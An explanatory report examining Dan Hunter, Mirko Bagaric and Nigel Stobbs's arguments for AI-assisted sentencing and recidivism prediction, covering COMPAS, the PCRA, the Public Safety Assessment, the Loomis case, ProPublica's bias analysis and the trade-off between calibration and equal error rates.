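# Dan Hunter and Mirko Bagaric's case for algorithmic sentencing and AI prediction of reoffending

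## The authors, their papers and the risk tools they defend

Algorithmic sentencing is the use of computer programs to help decide what happens to people whom the police have charged or the courts have convicted. In practice most such programs do something narrower than the name suggests. They are risk assessment tools: formulas that turn facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, into a score for the chance of a later arrest, conviction or missed court date. American courts, probation offices and parole boards have used them for decades, and critics object that they are secret, inaccurate or unfair to Black defendants. Three Australian legal scholars, Dan Hunter, Mirko Bagaric and Nigel Stobbs, take the other side. They hold that the formulas already predict recidivism better than judges do, and that careful design can make them fairer as well. (Recidivism means reoffending.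 Researchers usually measure it by new arrests or convictions, because nobody records undetected crime.)

### The authors and their works

Hunter came to the subject through computing. His 1995 master's thesis dealt with legal theory in the "AI and law" movement, whose members had been trying since the 1970s to write legal rules as computer programs, and Swinburne University of Technology's *Setting a precedent in the use of artificial intelligence* credits him with more than twenty years of work on AI in law. He was the founding dean of Swinburne's law school in Melbourne and had become dean of law at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) by 2020. Stobbs was a senior lecturer in the same faculty. Bagaric, who was Swinburne's dean of law in 2022, came to the subject through sentencing law. In a 2015 article in the University of New South Wales Law Journal, he called for the abolition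 of the "instinctive synthesis", the method by which Australian judges weigh all the factors together to reach a single sentence without stating what each factor contributed. He argues that judges have different intuitions, so similar offenders get different sentences and nobody can see why. A formula appeals to someone with that complaint because its weights have to be written down.

Their main works on the subject, in order, are these:

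- *Can Sentencing Be Enhanced by the Use of Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), by Stobbs, Hunter and Bagaric in the Criminal Law Journal, makes the case for Australia. According to Swinburne University of Technology's *Artificial intelligence to enhance Australian judiciary system*, it starts from the more than 200 considerations that can influence a sentence, which a computer could sort and weigh consistently.
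- Bagaric and Wolf (2018), in *Sentencing by Computer*, a side branch without Hunter or Stobbs, take up computers that would set the sentence itself.
- Bagaric, Hunter and Stobbs (2020), in *Erasing the Bias Against Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Future Criminality*, concentrate on forecasts of reoffending. They add a diagnosis of the resistance, algorithm aversion: the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a formula even after seeing the formula do better.
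- Hunter, Bagaric and Stobbs (2020), in *A Framework for the Efficient and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, widen the subject to policing and list the steps by which courts might adopt AI.
- Bagaric and Hunter's chapter "Enhancing the Integrity of the Sentencing Process through the Use of Artificial Intelligence" puts their case among philosophers and penal theorists, in the volume edited by Ryberg and Roberts, *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).
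- Bagaric, Svilar and colleagues (2022), in *The Solution to the Pervasive Bias and Discrimination in the Criminal Justice System*, with Hunter and Stobbs among the five authors, go on the offensive. Here algorithms are part of the cure for discrimination by police, prosecutors and judges.

The 2017 article was meant to lead to a practical project. QUT's *Could algorithms help magistrates and judges in making sentencing decisions?* describes a proposed trial in which Australian magistrates and judges would receive historical and predictive data to help them sentence. The 2020 and 2022 articles, though, appeared in American law reviews and deal mostly with American law and tools.

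### Why bail, sentencing and parole call for a forecast

Bail is the release of a charged person until the case is over. The court has to decide whether the defendant is likely to return for trial and whether he or she is likely to commit an offence in the meantime. Many American courts also demand a sum of money, which the defendant forfeits by not appearing. Bagaric and colleagues say about 450,000 people are in custody because they cannot afford that sum. None has yet been convicted of the charge, which makes a wrong forecast at this stage especially hard to defend.

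American sentencing law has five broad aims: retribution, general deterrence (discouraging other people), specific deterrence (discouraging this offender), rehabilitation and community protection. The chance of reoffending affects the last three. A high chance is a reason for a longer term, which keeps the offender away from the public and is meant to be a stronger deterrent, while a low chance is a reason for a shorter one, since the public needs less protection and reform seems more likely. Bagaric and colleagues call the chance of reoffending the single most important influence on sentencing outcomes, which may be true in the United States. But the chance of reoffending does not affect how much punishment the crime deserves, so a judge who puts retribution first would still have to decide most of the sentence on other grounds, even with a perfect forecast.

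US federal sentencing already uses a crude form of prediction. The federal guidelines set a range of penalties based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal history, which serves largely as a proxy for future offending. The guidelines have been only advisory since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005), but judges still passed 51% of federal sentences within the recommended range in 2018.

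A parole board can release a prisoner on conditions before the full term has run, and it gives heavy weight to the prisoner's likelihood of reoffending. Probation, which the authors sometimes confuse with parole, is a sentence that the offender serves in the community under supervision. Bagaric and colleagues cite a study of 454,223 people on probation or federal supervised release, in which about 16% had their release revoked for a new crime within a year and about 34% within three years, and they conclude that human parole decisions are generally poor. The figures don't support that conclusion, because judges, not parole boards, impose probation and supervised release. A reoffending rate among released people also doesn't by itself show bad forecasting. If a board knowingly released people who each had a one-in-three chance of reoffending, about a third of them would reoffend even though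 the board had predicted the risk accurately.

A mistaken prediction does the same kinds of harm at all three stages. Either someone is imprisoned needlessly or for too long because the decision-maker wrongly expected a crime, or someone else becomes the victim of a crime the decision-maker didn't expect.

### Three ways of making the forecast

Judges have always used unstructured judgment. A judge, board member or clinician considers the person and the file and forms an impression from experience, without a formula. Hunter and Bagaric treat this method as the baseline and think it is very easy to beat, since in their view it does barely better than a coin toss.

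Actuarial tools predict reoffending much as insurers predict claims. The developer takes the records of many past defendants, finds which recorded facts correlate with later offending, gives each fact a weight, and combines the weights into a score. The forecast for a new defendant is the reoffending rate of past defendants with the same score, so it describes a group. If 30% of people with a certain score were arrested again, the score can't show whether this defendant will be one of them. Bagaric and colleagues write that such tools identify the variables that caused past offenders to reoffend, which is too strong. The method needs only facts that correlate with reoffending, whether or not they cause it, and this is one reason a fact can predict well and still be unfair to punish someone for.

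Risk-and-needs tools also help officials choose a treatment programme that might lower the risk of reoffending. They record fixed facts, such as past convictions, and things that could change, such as drug use, work or family ties. The Ohio Risk Assessment System is a common example. The First Step Act, a prison reform of December 2018, required the US Attorney General to create a risk-and-needs system for federal prisoners.

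The last two methods are less distinct than the authors suggest. Hunter and colleagues state that a risk-and-needs score is not designed to predict reoffending, but then say the best risk-and-needs tools predict it with 70% accuracy. Bagaric and colleagues take the same figure from the same source, a 2010 guide for policymakers by Edward Latessa and Brian Lovins, but attribute it to risk assessment tools in general. This inconsistency probably does little harm, because many tools serve both purposes, but readers can't tell from these two articles which kind of tool reaches 70%.

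### COMPAS, the PCRA and the Public Safety Assessment

Bagaric, Svilar and colleagues report that American criminal justice was using more than sixty kinds of risk assessment tool by 2022. Three of them matter most for this report, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, now Equivant. It uses a questionnaire that yields 137 data points about the defendant to produce risk scores, which officials read as a low, medium or high chance of reoffending. Courts have used it for bail and at sentencing. The formula is a trade secret, which led to the best-known lawsuit in the field. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS assessment, and the defence could not examine how the scores were calculated. Loomis argued that this denied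 him due process. *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process* records that the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim in 2016. That year ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Hunter and colleagues agree with the critics at least in objecting to the secrecy.

The PCRA (Post Conviction Risk Assessment) is a federal government tool that probation officers use on people already under supervision. It scores criminal history along with employment, education and family relationships, which can change. The score represents a probability of rearrest and helps officers decide on conditions and programmes. Federal judges do not use it to fix sentences. This limit is easy to miss because Hunter and Bagaric cite the PCRA, their favourite example of a fair tool, in support of using risk tools at sentencing.

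The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is the simplest. Its developers, with money from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, worked from about 1.5 million bail decisions in some 300 American jurisdictions and kept nine factors:

- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is for a violent offence
- whether another charge was already pending
- any earlier conviction for a minor offence
- any earlier conviction for a serious offence
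- any earlier conviction for violence
- a missed court date in the past two years
- a missed court date before that
- any earlier sentence of imprisonment

The PSA requires no interview, and its list of factors includes neither race nor gender. It uses the listed factors to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, commit a new offence or commit a new violent offence. Its formula is public, and Hunter and colleagues observe that it has therefore avoided the disputes over secrecy that surround COMPAS.

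When the authors described the three tools in 2020, courts in several states used COMPAS, the federal probation service used the PCRA throughout its system, and New Jersey and Alaska used the PSA, which had largely replaced cash bail there. Parole boards were the first to adopt actuarial instruments. Only Illinois used one in 1970, but 28 of the 32 states that still had parole did by 2004. Virginia became the first state to use one in sentencing in 1994.

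These risk tools don't look much like the artificial intelligence in the authors' titles. Hunter and colleagues use "AI" to mean deep neural networks, programs that learn patterns from very large sets of examples by adjusting their own internal weights. The PSA calculates its scores from nine facts using simple arithmetic. The authors propose to train a neural network on the factors from existing tools and records of who reoffended, but the track record they rely on belongs mainly to the older, simpler formulas.

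### Predicting a crime and recommending a sentence

The authors want computers both to predict whether a person will reoffend and to recommend a sentence, and their articles move between the two tasks with little warning. A program can do either without the other. Sentencing Advisor, an early system that Richard Gruner described in 1989, used about 200 if-then rules drawn from the federal guidelines to work out a sentence, and it made no predictions. The PSA predicts reoffending but does not recommend a sentence.

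For the second job, Hunter and colleagues imagine a neural network trained on every past sentencing decision in a jurisdiction. The inputs would be the facts of each case, such as remorse, youth, violence and previous convictions, and the output would be the sentence the judge gave. After hundreds of thousands of examples, the network could predict the sentence in a new case. A forecast of reoffending can be checked against whether the person is later arrested again. Arrest records have faults, but they are at least an outside check. The sentencing network's predictions could be checked only against the decisions of the same judges whom Hunter and colleagues accuse of inconsistency and racial bias. They reply that designers must first clear the data of discrimination, but someone would then have to decide what the sentences ought to have been, and more data would not settle that question.

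Such a network might be more useful for showing judges where sentences are inconsistent. Hunter told Swinburne University of Technology that AI could show a judge that five similar cases had ended quite differently. The 2017 article cites a study of 71,000 offences which suggested that one court in Victoria was three times as likely as others in the state to imprison people for the same offence. Hunter expects computers to begin as an aid of this sort and sees no reason why automated sentencing should not follow, since people already accept speed cameras. That comparison supports his case less than he supposes, because a speed camera attaches a fixed penalty to a single measured fact, while sentencing is hard because judges must weigh more than 200 considerations, by the authors' own count.

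New Jersey separates the forecast from the recommendation. Its courts enter the PSA scores into a second instrument, the Decision Making Framework, which combines them with the current charge and recommends release or detention. If the charge is murder, rape or robbery, it recommends against release whatever the PSA score. Officials chose that rule and could have chosen another without changing any forecast. Judges also decide for themselves how to act on a forecast. In Virginia, judges still sent 59% of the defendants whom the state's tool rated as low risk to prison. Nearly all the evidence on whether computers outdo judges, including most of what Hunter, Bagaric and Stobbs cite, concerns forecasts rather than sentences.

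## What the authors propose and why

Bagaric and colleagues wrote *Erasing the Bias* because they thought misguided criticism was slowing the spread of risk assessment tools in American courts. Their argument has five steps:

1. The chance that a defendant will reoffend does more than anything else to decide bail, sentence and parole.
2. Judges estimate that chance badly.
3. Good formulas estimate it much better.
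4. People resist the formulas anyway, largely from an irrational distrust of computers, and forget that human judges are biased too.
5. Where a formula really is unfair, the fault lies in its variables or its data. Developers can find and remove it, which is much harder to do with a judge's unconscious bias.

They conclude that courts should rely on formulas far more than they do now, and they expect many defendants to benefit, because better forecasts would spare some of them a needless prison term. Hunter and colleagues instead stress that people who are likely to reoffend would get longer terms. Both could happen at once, and whether the prison population grows or shrinks depends on how much risk officials decide to tolerate.

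Steps 2 and 3 are claims of fact. Step 4 is more open to objection, because someone could accept everything before it and still object to the formulas, for instance by arguing that a court owes a defendant reasons. The authors need to show that such objections are mistaken, but they mostly offer a psychological explanation of why people hold them. In step 5, they say the results can't be racist if neither the formula nor the data contains any racism. That is close to true by definition, and the dispute is over whether anyone can meet that condition.

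### A network trained on past sentences

Both 2020 articles explain modern AI by describing an imaginary network that learns from every past sentence in a jurisdiction. The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the facts, the last gives the sentence, and those between are called hidden layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program then compares each prediction with the sentence the judge gave and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, working backwards from the output in a process called back-propagation.

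The inputs in the example include the judge's name, the time of day and the colour of the defendant's clothes. The authors call the last two presumably irrelevant, but the training program can't exclude them for that reason. If judges are harsher when tired, as the authors believe, the time of day helps predict the sentence and the network will use it.

Suppose one judge gives 12 months for a certain burglary, another gives 24 months on the same facts, and they hear equal numbers of cases. A network that receives the judge's name will predict 12 months for one and 24 for the other. Without the name, a network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 18 months, for both. Similar cases then get similar sentences, which is a gain by Hunter and Bagaric's own standard. But the only reason for choosing 18 months is that it lies halfway between the two judges' sentences, so if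 both sentences were too harsh, the predicted one will be too.

A network that forecasts reoffending largely avoids this problem, because it learns from what offenders did later. Bagaric and colleagues point to New Zealand's Department of Corrections, whose researchers used the records of 133,000 offenders to estimate each person's chance of reoffending and of going to prison for it. The estimate of imprisonment, however, is still partly a prediction of what judges will do.

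The example also undercuts Bagaric and colleagues' reassurance that computers will not escape human control because "the formula is always coded by human beings". That is a fair description of a tool like the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up nine facts. In a neural network, people choose the inputs, the layers and the training method, but the training sets the weights, which determine how much remorse or a past conviction counts.

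Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that learned systems "lack explanatory coherence". They give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, where people asked how the program had found its winning move. But soon afterwards they compare AI to a pocket calculator. They also quote Richard Susskind, a writer on legal technology, who observed in 2000 that AI systems are usually transparent because they can explain their reasoning. This was reasonable for rule-based programs such as Sentencing Advisor, the 1989 system, which could list the rules it had applied, in order, but a neural network cannot produce such a list.

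### Is it irrational to distrust a formula?

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from psychology. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five experiments with a total of 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each real applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well that person had done compared with classmates. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same facts.

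The experimenters randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 90. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants and the true results. Another made its own forecasts and saw the results. A third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. In other experiments, the participants forecast rankings of American states, or chose between the model and another person.

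The model beat the humans in all five experiments. Yet people who had seen it make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in a formula faster than in a person after the same mistake. The participants' choice can fairly be called irrational, because they picked the worse forecaster when only their own bonus was at stake and it depended only on accuracy.

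Bagaric and colleagues stretch the finding much further. They call the distrust innate, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues thought people might well trust an algorithm until they saw it err. They also write that people prefer flawed human forecasts to flawless algorithmic ones, but the models in these experiments made mistakes, and seeing those mistakes put people off. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain of this kind of overreach in *Algorithm appreciation*, which argues that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. They note that an influential paper on what happens after people see an algorithm err (evidently the one by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey) has become a standard citation for how often people use algorithms in general.

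The authors' own survey of the research supports the same conclusion. They describe an experiment by Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol, who gave people numerical advice in an identical format and told them it came from either a human or a computer. Participants showed no general preference for the human. They turned to human advisers after the computer gave them bad advice, because they thought its error was a basic flaw that would recur, whereas a person could learn. That belief is often correct about a fixed formula, which will repeat a mistake when given the same facts until somebody changes it.

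Other people in the survey objected to algorithms for reasons besides error. Reuben Binns and colleagues gave participants imaginary cases in which an algorithm decided on loans or insurance. Some called the process dehumanising or disliked having no chance to negotiate, and one said it was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". In another study, by Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal, people divided rent and household chores, either with a website's algorithm or by talking it over. They generally thought the divisions they had discussed were fairer, partly because they had heard what the others wanted. These objections don't depend on a mistake about accuracy, because people wanted a hearing or an explanation, which a better forecast doesn't provide.

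The charge of irrationality fits some critics, such as a judge who repeats the participants' mistake by dropping a better formula after one conspicuous failure, but not a defendant who asks why the score is high. Judges may be especially prone to this mistake, since Dietvorst and colleagues mention earlier work in which experts relied less on formulas than other people did and forecast worse as a result.

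Giving people some control over an algorithm's forecasts may reduce their aversion to it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported three further studies in which people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and forecast better as a result. Hunter and colleagues took this as a reason to leave judges in control.

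### The framework from policing to parole

Hunter and colleagues begin their framework before any arrest. Police in Los Angeles used PredPol, a program that treats one offence as making another more likely nearby and soon afterwards, much as earthquakes do. It uses the type, time and place of past offences to grade the squares of a map by risk, and commanders can send patrols accordingly. Police in Chicago scored people from 1 to more than 500 on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. The authors also favour programs that analyse security camera footage, like one at Swinburne that learns normal movement on campus and alerts guards to anything unusual. They admit that studies of predictive policing are few and inconclusive, and they want its costs compared with those of hiring more officers.

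They are less cautious about privacy, which they call a weak right. They argue that automated cameras differ little from ordinary ones and may intrude less, because an officer looks only when the program raises an alarm. But they also explain that the cost of labour keeps police from watching most cameras live. Without that cost, police can monitor every camera all day, which is a large change even if the cameras stay the same.

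At the bail stage, the authors want to forecast flight as well as crime, and New Jersey is their model. They report that crime there fell after the state introduced the Public Safety Assessment, while the cost of supervising released defendants rose. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the tool caused the fall. Bagaric and colleagues add that New Jersey courts could release people on condition that they got treatment for addiction or mental illness, but waiting lists for free services were so long that the pretrial period could end first. An accurate forecast is of limited use if the court can't arrange the conditions that would make release safe.

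Hunter and colleagues want sentencing to be based on a public list of factors, weighted by machine learning, and a clear statement of what punishment is for. They would also include a measure of the harm to victims, to keep sentences proportionate to the crime. The weights can conflict with the statement of purpose, because they are learned from past sentences and reflect whatever aims the judges had, stated or not. If a legislature decided that rehabilitation should count for more than it has, someone would have to override the learned weights by hand. The authors also promise faster sentencing, but do not estimate how much of the current delay comes from judges' deliberation.

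For parole decisions, the authors propose using their other network, which learns from records of who reoffended. They quote a critic who says that such tools measure how risky a prisoner is but never determine whether the prisoner is risky at all, so everyone on parole is treated as dangerous to some degree. They reply that machine learning can improve the weights. This doesn't answer the objection, because a more accurate network would still give everyone a score. A parole board could answer it by ignoring scores below a chosen level of risk.

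The article ends with recommendations, in this order:

1. Evaluate the AI that police and courts already use, asking whether it works, whether it is worth the money and whether it is racially biased.
2. Judge future systems by the aims of criminal law: less crime, a safer community, and consistent and proportionate punishment.
3. Publish the programs that bear on sentencing and parole. Keep crime-detection programs secret, but have a panel of former judges, lawyers, scholars and computer scientists review them.
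4. Plan research across the whole system, because a forecast that helps at one stage will often help at another.
5. Give lawyers, and judges above all, a central part in developing the tools.
6. Treat the results as support for judges' decisions and leave judges free to depart from them.

Under the fifth item, the authors want a judicial taskforce, guidelines for ethical algorithms, standards for datasets, training for judges and a statement of likely effects before any new system goes into use. They also want experts to advise judges on the political use of AI, since politicians could run a sentencing program on a judge's cases and use the results to call the judge soft on crime. Judges' support is far from certain. One Virginia judge, who told the researchers Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics," paid little attention to the state's risk worksheets.

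The opening recommendation does not fit well with the five-step argument. Hunter and colleagues ask for more research on whether algorithmic tools predict reoffending better than other techniques, yet in the same year the same three men treated that question as settled. The call for research is easier to defend, but they weaken it by adding that a moratorium would be pointless because police and courts will use AI anyway. If an evaluation showed that a tool was inaccurate or biased, suspending it would be the obvious response.

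### How far a score should bind a judge

Hunter and colleagues would keep every score advisory. A judge should look at it but may depart from it, for example when the offender or the offence is unusual. The same applies to a computer's recommended sentence, which they describe as a reference point. They think just requiring judges to look at the figures would make decisions more rational.

Bagaric and colleagues begin with the same arrangement but go further. At first judges could ignore the computer's decision without explanation, but in time they would have to adopt it unless they gave reasons for rejecting it. How much this would bind them depends on details the article leaves out. Judges could easily reject the decision if any sincere reason were enough, but most would probably follow it to be safe if appeal courts examined their reasons closely. It also matters whether the rule covers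 only the forecast or the sentence as well, which the article doesn't make clear. The article doesn't give a level of accuracy that would justify the change either.

Letting judges override the tool without giving reasons in the early years also seems a mistake, because that is when everyone needs to learn where it goes wrong. In their account of bail reform in Nashville, the authors report that federal civil rights officials advised the courts to record why they overrode the tool and to check the overrides for a pattern of bias.

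The leading American case makes the later stage harder to defend. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that indicated a high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision in ruling out probation. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

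Loomis complained that the formula's secrecy kept him from checking its accuracy, that a score drawn from group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool took gender into account. He lost 7–0 in the Wisconsin Supreme Court, with two concurring opinions (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016), and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). The Wisconsin court allowed the scores only within limits, however, and it upheld this sentence because the judge had independent reasons for it and the scores had not been decisive. The justices' concerns included that the risk factors might correlate with race and that nobody had tested the tool on Wisconsin's own population (Urban Milwaukee, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*). Even so, Freeman (2016) contends in *Algorithmic Injustice*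 that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

Under the proposed rule, judges would have to follow the score unless they could explain why not, so the score alone would be sufficient grounds for a sentence. This would reverse the reasoning in *Loomis*, where the sentence stood because the judge had grounds besides the score. Publishing the formula would answer one of Loomis's complaints but would not resolve this difficulty.

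European law draws a similar line. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. Other tools that help police assess the risk of reoffending, or help judges apply the law to a case, count as high-risk and must meet requirements such as human oversight. An optional score that a judge weighs alongside the evidence could probably satisfy these rules. A score that judges must follow by default is hard to reconcile with the Act's preamble, which says that humans must make the final decision in court.

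### What publishing the formula would achieve

The authors side with Loomis on secrecy. Bagaric and colleagues argue that punishment is the harshest thing a state does to its citizens, so a company's commercial interests can't justify hiding how a court reached its decision. They want public institutions to develop the tools, or the government to buy all the rights from the developer and publish how the tools work. Hunter and colleagues make an exception for crime detection because offenders who knew how the tools worked would adapt. For example, if drug dealers knew that a camera program flagged anyone who approached four people within an hour as a possible dealer, they would approach only three.

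Publishing COMPAS would have helped Loomis by showing which population it compared him with. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court didn't know whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. With a published formula as short as the Public Safety Assessment's, a defendant could also add up the points and see which fact had raised the score.

If a neural network's code and weights were published, a defence lawyer could remove an old conviction from the inputs and see whether the score changed, and researchers could measure how often the network was wrong. But the weights would be a very long list of numbers, and nobody could find in them a reason to dispute in court. Bagaric and colleagues come close to admitting this. They say that the data matter more than the algorithm, and they cite the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who think that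 disclosing source code is not the solution and prefer to audit a system's inputs and outputs. Yet a few pages later Bagaric and colleagues demand total transparency. Hunter and colleagues ask judges to lead the development of AI that can explain itself, which suggests that they don't expect publication to be enough. Neither group says whether it would accept a slightly less accurate formula that a defendant could check by hand.

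## Whether risk scores are biased against Black defendants

As US Attorney General, Eric Holder asked the US Sentencing Commission to study whether the risk scores used at sentencing were biased. In 2016 the commission had no such study under way, so the news organisation ProPublica did its own study of COMPAS, the commercial tool whose scores the judge cited in the Loomis case. ProPublica reported the results to the public that May in *Machine Bias*, and its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the method and figures.

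### What ProPublica found in Broward County

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, with errors in just under 4% of a sample of 400. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more, which the developer of COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

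The table gives the results for Black and white defendants, who made up most of the 7,214 people with two years of records. The base rate is the share of a group recorded as reoffending. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders the tool labelled higher risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it labelled low risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
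| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk labels that proved correct | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labeled higher risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores, not medium ones, the ratio rose to three. Black defendants were also 45% more likely to be labeled higher risk than white defendants of the same age and gender with similar past crimes and the same later record of reoffending.

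*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in building its two-year dataset and kept too many reoffenders in it. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the base rates and the last row of the table are probably too high. The correction makes little difference to the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

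### Why Northpointe could also be right

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica's own data showed the tool to be fair. According to Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the company pointed out that Black and white defendants labeled high-risk had about the same chance of rearrest, roughly 60% over two years. This is a form of calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same chance of reoffending, whatever their group. The last row of the table supports the company. If anything, the label was slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

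Both claims are true, and a small example shows how. Suppose 50 out of 100 people will reoffend, and a tool has a false negative rate of 40%. It labels 30 of the 50 reoffenders high risk. If 60% of its high-risk labels are correct, it must also give that label to 20 of the 50 people who will not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 40%.

Now take a second group of 100, in which only 30 will reoffend. With the same false negative rate and equally reliable labels, the tool labels 18 of the reoffenders high risk and 12 other people by mistake. But 70 people in this group will not reoffend, and 12 out of 70 is 17%. The general formula is:

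FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

A designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% by labelling fewer of its members. But to keep the label 60% reliable, the tool would have to miss 74% of that group's reoffenders, against 40% in the other group. Alternatively, the designer could let the same label mean a different risk in each group. Mayson cites several mathematical proofs that no tool can make all three measures equal when base rates differ, unless its predictions are perfect.

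In Broward County, the difference in base rates alone makes the Black false positive rate 1.63 times the white one. The difference in false negative rates multiplies that ratio by another 1.38, because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. This gap is to be expected when a single cut-off is applied to a group with higher scores. The labels were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which lowers the ratio to about 1.9.

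ProPublica answered Northpointe that things look very different to defendants, especially those the tool misclassifies. That is a fair point about who is harmed by the mistakes, but it doesn't show that the formula treats people of equal risk differently. Calibration by itself isn't much of a defence either, because a formula that gave every defendant the average reoffending rate of his or her racial group would be perfectly calibrated but clearly unfair.

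### The reply from Hunter, Bagaric and Stobbs

Hunter and Bagaric's best argument is the last of their five steps, that bias in a formula is easier to correct than a judge's unconscious bias. A judge who punishes Black defendants more heavily may sincerely deny it, and nobody can rerun that judge's decisions with the defendant's race changed. Researchers can run a formula on thousands of old cases, find the variable that works against a group, and remove it or change its weight. ProPublica's study gives this some support, because its reporters could count COMPAS's errors without seeing the formula.

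Bagaric and colleagues accept that a formula can discriminate through a proxy, a variable other than race that correlates with it. Their example is a tool that rates university graduates as low risk, which would disadvantage Black Americans because fewer of them have degrees. They think developers can identify such variables with standard statistical methods and then control for them.

Their evidence about judges is inexact. Bagaric and colleagues report that, among more than 77,000 offenders, Black offenders received prison terms over 12% longer than white offenders, other things being equal. Hunter and colleagues put the gap at 22%, among more than 59,250 offenders. Both groups cite the same two studies, by Everett and Wojtkiewicz (2002) and by Abrams and colleagues (2012), but don't say which one their figure comes from. At least one of these citations must be imprecise, and neither percentage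 should be given much weight.

Both articles also describe a 2015 study for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which William Rhodes and colleagues estimated the gap in federal prison terms at 5–10% between 2005 and 2012, after accounting for the factors in the sentencing guidelines. The researchers were more troubled by how much judges differed in their treatment of Black men relative to white men, because differences between the cases could not easily explain this variation.

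Even a reliable figure for judges would be hard to compare with ProPublica's. The sentencing studies compare offenders with similar criminal records, so they leave out any disadvantage that comes through the record, while ProPublica's false positive rates include it. ProPublica's estimate that holds past crimes constant is a closer match, but it measures the chance of getting a risk label, not the length of a sentence.

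Hunter and Bagaric hardly engage with ProPublica's finding, though both of their 2020 articles cite *Machine Bias* in a footnote. Bagaric and colleagues cite a later study of accuracy by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid when they mention that COMPAS wrongly labelled some Black defendants high risk, which they treat as a design fault of some algorithms. Neither article discusses the gap between the false positive rates or the conflict with calibration. Hunter and colleagues recommend checks for racial bias but don't say which measure those checks should use.

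Bagaric and colleagues offered their advice as timely guidance for the tool that the First Step Act required for federal prisoners. They described the tool, since named PATTERN, as not yet developed, and expected the Act to apply to about 30% of federal prisoners. A designer following their advice to avoid direct and indirect discrimination would still have to choose between equally reliable labels and equal false positive rates.

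### The PCRA and the New York simulation

Both articles support the PCRA, Hunter and Bagaric's favourite example of a fair tool, by quoting Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp's 2016 study of 34,794 federal offenders. Black and white offenders with the same score had essentially the same probability of rearrest. Black offenders scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on average (d = 0.34), so the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference in average scores.

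This is good evidence that the PCRA is calibrated, but Northpointe could say much the same of COMPAS. When a calibrated tool gives one group higher scores on average, a single cut-off will usually label a larger share of that group's non-reoffenders high-risk. The PCRA also fails a standard that Hunter and colleagues set on the same page, that computerised decisions should not lead to more severe outcomes for some racial groups than for others. If judges act on the scores, a group with higher average scores will get more severe outcomes.

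Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that criminal history is not a proxy for race. Mayson points out that they define a proxy as a variable that stands in for race and predicts nothing by itself. Critics such as Bernard Harcourt use the word for any variable that correlates with race, as criminal history does. Bagaric and colleagues use it in both senses. They list criminal history among the possible proxies that designers must watch for, and later quote the finding that it isn't one. Removing criminal history would take away one of the tool's strongest predictors, but keeping it would preserve most of the racial gap in scores.

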